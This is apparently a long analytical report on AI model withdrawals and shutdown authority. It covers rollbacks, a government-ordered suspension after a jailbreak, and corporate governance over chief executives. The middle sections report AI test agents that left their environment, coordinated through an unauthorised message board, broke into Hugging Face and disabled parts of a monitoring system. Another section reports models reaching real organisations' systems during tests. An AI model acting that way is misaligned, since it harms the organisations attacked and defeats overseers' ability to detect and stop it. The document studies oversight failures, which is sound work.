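OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. This was a product decision rather than a response to danger. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's manner, and Altman announced the next day that paying subscribers could choose it again. OpenAI could restore it quickly because it was still serving the model to developers through its API.

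Users' complaints pushed OpenAI to fix GPT-4o in April and to bring the model back in August. A company that withdrew a popular model for safety reasons would have a much better reason to hold firm than OpenAI had in August, but it might face similar pressure from users and might not be free to publish its evidence.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case from 2026 involved Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic built on the same underlying model and released on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations to help defend their software.

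Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The remaining events took place on Friday, June 12.

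| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials try for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, by the government's account |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a legal directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
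| 9:59 p.m. | Requests to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API begin to fail |

The first two entries are hard to reconcile, and both come from unnamed people quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without earlier signs that the government saw a national security threat. The later times are better documented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the directive, and IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the status notice. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped responding.

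Anthropic cut off API access 4 hours and 38 minutes after receiving the directive and about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. Willison could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps at 9:01 p.m., eleven minutes after the status page announced the suspension.

The directive barred access only for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

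Anthropic had some good reasons to resist the informal demand. It considered the jailbreak minor, and its later tests supported this. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability, every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. A person familiar with the government's thinking disagreed, and told Axios there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

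Anthropic acted under a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that threatened criminal and civil penalties. Given that threat and the refusal, the case is better evidence of how fast the company can withdraw a model than of how fast it would choose to. But the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic would hesitate over a graver danger.

Amodei took part in the talks with the government, but Anthropic's announcement has no named author, and the company has not disclosed who gave the internal order. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan describe a role for the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

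The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after nearly three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. For the most severe future jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but did not promise to take the model offline.

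### What takes time once someone gives the order

A rollback needs an earlier version that is safe to use. OpenAI had one in April 2025, since most ChatGPT users had been using it until that Thursday. Anthropic could send Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8, an older model already in service. A company that discovers a problem after a year may have a harder choice, because its last trustworthy version could be much weaker, or customers may have built products that don't work with the old version.

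Computing capacity also limits how quickly a company can return to an older version. Each server has to load the old weights before it can use them, and the company must keep enough servers running throughout to handle its traffic. If a model ran on 1,000 servers and engineers could safely switch 50 an hour, the change would take 20 hours.

Sending everyone to a model that is already running avoids the reloading but may overload that model. A log kept by IsDown (2026) shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m. on June 12, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. Displaced users may have caused the errors, but the log lists no cause, and Opus 4.8 had other errors earlier that week.

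A company can avoid most of this work if it leaves some users without a replacement. Anthropic gave developers no replacement, so their requests to Fable 5 returned an error. That may be one reason Anthropic finished in hours, while OpenAI, which kept ChatGPT working normally throughout, needed a day.

Withdrawing a model takes another step when partners host it. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It had to ask Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon posted that notice about half an hour before Anthropic's own API stopped serving the model, so Amazon does not seem to have delayed the withdrawal. Nobody has published when the last cloud copy stopped serving users.

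Repairing a model across several clouds can take much longer than cutting it off, because a repair has to work properly on every platform, while a withdrawal only requires each platform to refuse requests. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, and InfoQ (2025) reported on how hard it is to run the same service on three kinds of hardware. One of the faults sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic finished fixing it on Google's cloud on September 16 and on Amazon's two days later, according to FAUN.dev.

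Customers then have to adapt. 9to5Mac reported that when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, ongoing conversations ended with an error, new ones opened with another model, and the company told developers to update their software. The productivity company Notion had disabled Fable 5 by 11:04 p.m. and moved customers' automated agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Netlify, which hosts websites and passes requests on to AI models, did not post a notice about failing requests until 4:25 the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

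The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any of their suppliers could keep sending requests to a suspended model, and to record which model they used instead. A developer can still cut off access immediately, but managers who expect this to break hundreds of customers' products may want to warn those customers first, and the model would stay online in the meantime.

### Who acted, and what they withdrew

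The table gives the time before each company acted and the time it then needed to finish the withdrawal or rollback. Some figures are approximate because companies seldom publish exact times.

| Case | What the company withdrew | Time before it acted | Time to finish | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, November 2022 | A public demonstration | 2 days after launch | Not known | Meta, including LeCun |
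| Gemini, February 2024 | Images of people | 1–2 days after complaints spread | Not known | Google, with an explanation by Raghavan |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | One version of the model | 3 days to the stopgap, 4 to the rollback | About 24 hours | OpenAI and Altman |
| Grok, July 2025 | The chatbot's replies on X | Up to 16 hours after the faulty update | Within the same 16 hours | Grok's account on X |
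| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The whole model, from ChatGPT only | Planned; Altman announced its return after 1 day | Not known | OpenAI; Altman for the return |
| Grok, January 2026 | Some image functions | About 2 weeks to the first limit, 5 more days to the second | Gaps remained a day after the second | X's safety team |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Two whole models | 3 days after release | 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive | Anthropic, under a government order |

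Executives or company accounts made all of these announcements. No board, safety committee or trust took a visible part in any of them, though directors may have been consulted privately. Several of the cases involved offensive or embarrassing output, which managers can handle as an ordinary product problem, so it isn't surprising that the formal safety bodies had no public role.

Companies mostly withdrew as little as they could. Google and xAI switched off functions, and OpenAI reverted to the previous version. Meta removed the entire Galactica demo, but it had been up for only two days and hardly anyone depended on it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the only major commercial models in the table that a company withdrew entirely because of a safety concern, and that concern came from the government. None of these cases shows a company deciding on its own to shut down a leading model that its customers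 relied on.

### The cases nobody hears about

The table includes only cases that became public, and they may not be typical. OpenAI did not announce the April update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and a company could reverse a subtle update just as quietly. Engineers may have rolled back many faulty versions within minutes, before users noticed, in which case the usual response is faster than the table suggests. Companies may also have found serious faults and decided to leave the model running. Including those decisions would make the record look worse, but outsiders can't count them. The table excludes cancelled releases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's, because customers never had those models.

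The public cases also skew towards faults that are easy to see. Grok published its worst replies on a social network, and ChatGPT's users shared screenshots of its flattery. Someone who got real help with a biological weapon would keep quiet about it. Even harmless faults can last for weeks if they are hard to recognise. Users began to complain about the declining quality of Claude's answers in August 2025, but the decline first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic was still rolling out fixes in mid-September.

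## Do warnings reach the people who can stop a model?

A chief executive who can withdraw any model must first learn that something is wrong with it. At OpenAI, staff noticed worrying behaviour in late May 2026, but the company did not discover until July 20 that its models had broken into another firm's systems. OpenAI has since told some of its staff to pause an activity if they cannot quickly rule out a serious alert. That instruction covers research and testing but may not cover models that customers use.

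### From an alert to a decision

A warning usually starts when software flags odd behaviour or an employee, user or outsider notices it. Someone on duty then judges whether the problem is real and how serious it is, a step called triage. If it seems serious, they escalate the warning to someone more senior, who may pass it on again. It should eventually reach a person with the authority to stop the model, who decides whether the evidence justifies doing so.

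Triage is difficult because most alerts are harmless. Suppose a company runs 50,000 AI agents in a test, and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 and correctly flags the only two that are doing something dangerous. Staff then have 52 alerts to check. Someone who dismissed them all would be right 96% of the time but miss both real problems.

Escalation can fail even when triage goes well, because the employee who sees something strange may not know why it matters and so may not report it to the manager who would understand it.

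### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, played a smaller part, but the test used copies with reduced safeguards. The incident shows in unusual detail how warnings moved through a frontier AI company, although it did not involve a publicly deployed service.

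| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The warning did not lead to an effective response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
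| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Leaders of the response did not yet understand the role of the message board | Resumed testing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
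| July 19–20 | A new alert led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's models to the attack | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The team that saw the message board in May had an early clue that agents were cooperating when they were supposed to work separately. Responders found the board again on June 27. When the outage came a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know the board existed or why it mattered.

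The June alert is the clearest failure of triage. The security tool had detected the activity, and responders had traced it to the right test. But the test asked models to find and exploit security flaws, so the responders may have taken suspicious behaviour as a sign that the test was working. In its account of that day, OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders thought the test could continue.

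The decision to resume on July 7 is easier to defend, because staff had removed the compromised service and fixed the flaws they knew about. But if they had also understood what their colleagues saw in May and June, they would have had reason to worry about the agents as well as the server. By July 8, agents had regained unauthorised access to the internet.

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" seems right for the June alert, since staff had already connected it to a specific test they could have stopped.

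Staff may also have become used to this kind of behaviour. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A responder who has seen many strange but harmless tests has less reason to treat the next one as an emergency.

### How OpenAI found out

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of troubling behaviour to discover that its agent was responsible. One of Reuters' sources said Hugging Face had called the FBI before the companies spoke about it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when asked.

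OpenAI's later account supports the broad timeline. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI connected it to its own models nine days after it began. The alert that finally prompted an investigation was about later activity inside OpenAI's network. Information from Hugging Face then helped staff connect the two incidents.

CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers had traced activity against Hugging Face back to May, before the July attack. OpenAI's technical report also describes activity involving Hugging Face that month, but the company found no evidence connecting it to the attack.

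People could not have followed all of this activity by reading it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The three investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of their analysis, and described those agents as often unreliable.

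OpenAI already had software that looked for dangerous behaviour in models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI studied its monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour with hindsight, and a different kind of incident might be harder to catch. An alert alone would not have been enough, because staff had received one on June 27 and let the test continue.

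METR and Redwood's investigation doesn't settle who should have acted. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its responders knew and why they made their decisions. OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee oversaw its wider review, according to Fortune (2026). After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, The Decoder reported.

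### What OpenAI stopped afterwards

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the hacking test and prevented anyone from restarting it. OpenAI also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

The company took longer to stop every copy of the models involved. Staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work using the prototype's model family. On July 25, OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. But on July 29, staff found and shut down another version from the same family that had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt tests across the company, which should help.

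OpenAI said it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and kept its largest run on hold for longer, because of both the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. The pauses show that OpenAI's leaders could interrupt valuable research once they accepted that there was a serious problem.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a serious alert

For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams. The most important change for the people on duty is that OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

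A warning passes through several layers of software before it reaches the people who can stop a model. Relatively simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves, though the figure varies widely.

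OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to order a pause, so any pause should come within about an hour of the flag. Control Room, the company's system for stopping research jobs, can take another 35 seconds to stop the job's output. These times are targets, and they apply only if the monitor recognises the problem.

This is delegated stop authority because the teams have advance permission and don't need to ask Altman. The new rule also requires them to justify continuing after a serious alert, which leads to a pause unless they can show that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because responders did not think they needed to stop it.

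The rule would probably have stopped the test on June 27 if the system had given the alert its highest severity rating, because the activity was real and responders would have struggled to prove the alert was a false positive. But they might still have dismissed it as normal behaviour in a hacking test, or the system might have rated it too low for the rule to apply. Much depends on how OpenAI defines a severe alert and a false positive.

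OpenAI says less about who can restart an activity. It promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, including "decision rights" for consequential choices such as isolating systems, which suggests that these powers were not clear enough in July. A rule for restarting would be especially useful, since OpenAI had already interrupted its tests once before resuming them on July 7.

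The company is also working on systems to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Such systems depend on monitors that the models cannot interfere with. Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that OpenAI's agents had disabled parts of a monitoring system.

### Does the rule extend to public deployment?

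OpenAI requires the new monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, the requirement applies whenever the model uses tools. Read literally, this would cover customers' use of Astra as an agent since its release in September, but OpenAI announced the requirement before that release, while describing changes to its research practices. It did not explicitly give the paged teams authority over public services.

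Even on the broad reading, the teams might be allowed to stop only a particular task. "Pause the activity" is an odd way to describe withdrawing Astra from every customer after one agent caused an alert. A team could stop that agent, or perhaps a group of accounts showing the same behaviour, and leave the model available to everyone else.

OpenAI has automated controls for individual tasks in its products. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop a customer's work, including legitimate work. Users might also have to review an action the safeguards flagged. These controls can contain a problem without a decision from the chief executive, but they don't give an employee on duty permission to withdraw the model.

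There is good reason to set a higher bar for withdrawing a popular model than for pausing a test, because withdrawal interrupts work for millions of people while a pause delays some research. The public products also have protections that the July tests lacked. OpenAI later tried the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

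But that improvement doesn't cover what staff should do when those protections fail. OpenAI has not published a rule telling paged employees to take the model offline if they see a serious problem affecting many customers and still can't explain it after 30 minutes. They may have to find Altman or his designate, present the evidence and wait for a decision.

### Anthropic's summer of paused tests

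OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had reached systems belonging to three real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the problem to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing partner, that left the test environment connected to the internet.

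A search this large can find incidents that nobody recognised at the time, but too late to stop them. Anthropic seems to have started looking because a competitor had announced a problem, so its senior staff learned of these cases by an unusually indirect route. By then, at least one of the models, Mythos 5, had been deployed to selected customers. The pauses that followed applied to testing and training, not to those customers' access.

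Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused similar tests of its own. On August 31, Reuters reported that external testing had resumed with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also paused training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

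Anthropic restarted gradually. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others needed an updated monitoring tool. This is more cautious than restarting everything once the immediate fault is gone. It also resembles OpenAI's review of research workloads after July 20, although Anthropic's account does not show that it had a matching 30-minute rule.

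Anthropic expanded its "offline" monitoring, which generally means checking records after an action, to most other internal uses of its advanced agents. These checks can reveal a pattern that someone missed, but staff may learn about a fast-moving incident too late to prevent harm. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether Anthropic's monitors catch enough. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August Risk Report included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. In October, METR published a review of the company report's section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were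 still limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This affects everyone who relies on the Risk Reports to judge Anthropic's models. Directors and trustees may see more than the public, but they can't consider incidents the company never detected.

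### When an employee raises the alarm

Employees can notice problems that software misses, as the OpenAI team did in May. A formal reporting channel lets them raise concerns even if their manager doesn't respond or is part of the problem.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and promised to protect them from retaliation. The RSO had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. The policy also promised a way to send reports about the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors instead. The RSO still receives staff reports under the current policy.

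That exception matters because the RSO helps decide whether Anthropic keeps a model in service. Suppose an engineer believes that Jared Kaplan, presumably still the RSO, has approved a Risk Report that badly understates a model's danger. The engineer could argue that the complaint concerns Kaplan's conduct and should go to the board. But Kaplan might see it as an ordinary technical disagreement, and the complaint could then go back to him even though he made the disputed decision.

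The channel also deals with breaches of the policy, and Anthropic's current policy doesn't require the company to withdraw a dangerous model. An employee could therefore be right that a model should be withdrawn but have no breach to report. In that case, direct access to the directors or trustees would be more useful than an investigation into noncompliance.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations or problems with how the company applies the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate and correct substantiated violations. But the framework doesn't name a safety officer to receive these reports or set a deadline for telling the board about them.

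California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a minimum for both companies. Large frontier developers must offer an anonymous internal channel to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it to report serious dangers to the public and violations of the Act. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

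A quarterly update can help directors notice a pattern, but it is too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about eight weeks before the company connected its models to the Hugging Face attack. Even if someone had filed a formal report in May, the directors might not have received it until after the break-in, unless somebody decided it could not wait.

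## Can a board overrule a chief executive who wants to keep a model running?

A board can order a chief executive to take a model offline and can usually dismiss one who refuses, but it may not be able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within five days he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also controls most of the shareholder votes, and SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Elon Musk.

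### What a board may order

A majority of directors can pass a resolution ordering the chief executive to suspend a particular model by a set time, without dismissing anyone. If the chief executive refuses, the directors can give the same order to another officer, such as the chief technology officer, or appoint a new chief executive who will carry it out.

Staff might then receive conflicting instructions from the board and the chief executive. The board's would normally take legal precedence, but an engineer who has never met a director would probably ask a manager which to follow, and that manager probably reports to the chief executive.

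The chief executive often has a vote on the board. If the chief executive and one ally on a board of seven want to keep the model running, four of the other five directors must agree to withdraw it. A chief executive who also chairs the board, as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg do, has some influence over when the directors meet and what they discuss.

### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members and controlled the whole company. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair, were executives who would lose their positions. Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI. They were one vote short of a majority, so they needed Sutskever's vote. He had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman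 Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, a report on the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement included no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

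Brockman resigned the same day, and three more people soon followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power. It first responded by saying it remained committed to Murati and her team, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

But Murati, whom the directors had chosen to replace Altman, wanted him back and was keeping him informed. In a text exchange shown at the trial, Altman asked her during his removal whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch.

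Later that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. This made the threat much easier to carry out, since they could leave together and keep working on similar technology. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

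Shear, like Murati, was not a secure ally for the board. He threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

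The directors had a strong legal position throughout. A nonprofit has no shareholders who can vote directors out, and OpenAI's outside directors owned no equity. They gave way because they risked governing a company with hardly any staff.

Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. This probably strengthened support for Altman, though many employees also trusted him, and the board had told them almost nothing to justify its decision.

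### What the directors said they had not been told

In May 2024, Toner said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair defence of the launch as a safety decision, but a weaker answer to Toner's complaint, because a board can't review a product before launch if it first learns about it from social media.

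A more serious episode involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review powerful models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a still unreleased version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without waiting for the joint board's approval. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors, and that the outside directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them on the way out.

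Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said he was told that after learning of the test, the joint board did nothing to stop Microsoft's wider rollout. If so, the board could hold back a release but did not use its influence over a model already in use.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, discussed the India test at the 2026 trial. CryptoRank reports that she thought the model itself posed no major risk, but wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people followed reliably. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment as one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

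McCauley also testified about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. According to an account posted by Sarkari Forms, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had told him the model did not need a safety board's review. The account has probably merged two episodes, because it places the launch in India, but OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until a year after the India test. In either case, the directors complained that they could not rely on management to tell them whether anyone had followed the company's review process.

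Other testimony concerned Altman's honesty with colleagues. Murati said he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. If that is accurate, Altman was trying to change the membership of the board that supervised him. McCauley also said that after the dismissal, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

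### Altman's account and the outside review

Altman has described the episode as a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. He has said he should have handled his disagreement with Toner more gracefully, but he does not accept that he deserved to lose his job.

In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without warning important partners, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

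The review deserves some weight, though Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI never published the full report. The review's main finding is compatible with the former directors' testimony, because they could distrust what Altman said about safety reviews without believing that any model then in use was dangerous.

Toner said the directors moved quickly because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans. That concern was reasonable, but keeping their plans secret also meant that nobody had prepared Microsoft, the senior staff or the interim chief executive to support the decision.

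The trial did not settle who was right. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for Altman and OpenAI and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports.

### Would an order to withdraw a model have failed too?

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, it used its most disruptive power, and nobody was trying to take a model offline. The turmoil that followed is poor evidence of what would have happened if the directors had only ordered a model withdrawn and left Altman in his job.

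Such an order would probably meet less resistance. If a board told its chief executive to replace a suspect model with last year's version for two weeks, few staff would resign, because they would keep their jobs, their managers and most of their shares' value. The directors could also cite a specific test result, which is easier to defend than a general statement about candour, although they might have to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon.

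If the chief executive refuses, the directors must either back down or threaten dismissal, and everyone involved remembers how the 2023 crisis ended. A chief executive with loyal staff and a rich partner may reasonably expect to win a fight over dismissal, which makes it easier to refuse an order to pause or withdraw the model.

Even a failed dismissal can give a board some time. The directors' appointees ran OpenAI from Friday until Tuesday. If the dispute had been about a dangerous model, Murati or Shear could have taken it offline during those days, provided staff cooperated. Altman could have restored it after his return, but only publicly and under a new board. Before dismissing its chief executive in an emergency, a board should therefore choose an interim replacement who agrees with it about the model.

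### When the chief executive controls the votes

Meta's share structure gives its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, power over the board. He held 60.8% of the votes on April 1, 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), though he owns or controls only about 13.5% of the shares. Nearly all of his are Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one.

Eleven of the twelve people nominated to Meta's board in 2026 were independent of management by the company's standards. In principle, seven of them could order Zuckerberg to withdraw a model, or dismiss him as chief executive. But they could probably only delay him, because every director faces election each year and Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders together. He could elect a new board at the next annual meeting, if not sooner, and its members could reappoint him and restore the model.

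Musk's position at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is stronger. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes after its share sale, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before trading began. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) later put the figure above 85%, counting options and other shares he may receive in future.

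Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owned about 91.6% of those shares when the company filed. Class B holders also elect, and can remove, 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. The board therefore could not dismiss Musk if he refused its instruction to suspend Grok, and he could remove a majority of the directors. They might try to instruct another executive instead, but that executive would know that Musk was likely to remain in charge.

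This is unusual even among Musk's companies. Tesla's directors can remove any officer by a simple majority, although removing Musk would be very hard in practice, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX IPO Has A Stunning Clause Even Tesla Didn't Think Of*. Tesla and SpaceX were still negotiating a possible combination in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). A merger would change the voting percentages, but Musk has enough votes to keep control even after a very large purchase made with SpaceX shares. Buying the coding company Cursor for $60 billion reduced his share of the vote by less than one percentage point.

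Ordinary investors would not automatically gain control if he sold many of his shares, either. CII (2026), which represents large institutional investors, objected that Class B holders would keep the right to elect 51% of the directors as long as even one Class B share remained.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is different because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not one of its controlling shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes, according to SEC API's analysis of the June 2026 shareholder meeting. Neither has a majority alone, but they can elect the board if they vote together. Both are also directors.

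Alphabet's board could therefore overrule Pichai fairly easily if the founders supported it or stayed out of the dispute. If both founders wanted to keep a version of Gemini running, the rest of the board would have much the same problem as Meta's directors.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Can the board dismiss the chief executive? | What the controlling shareholders could do in reply |
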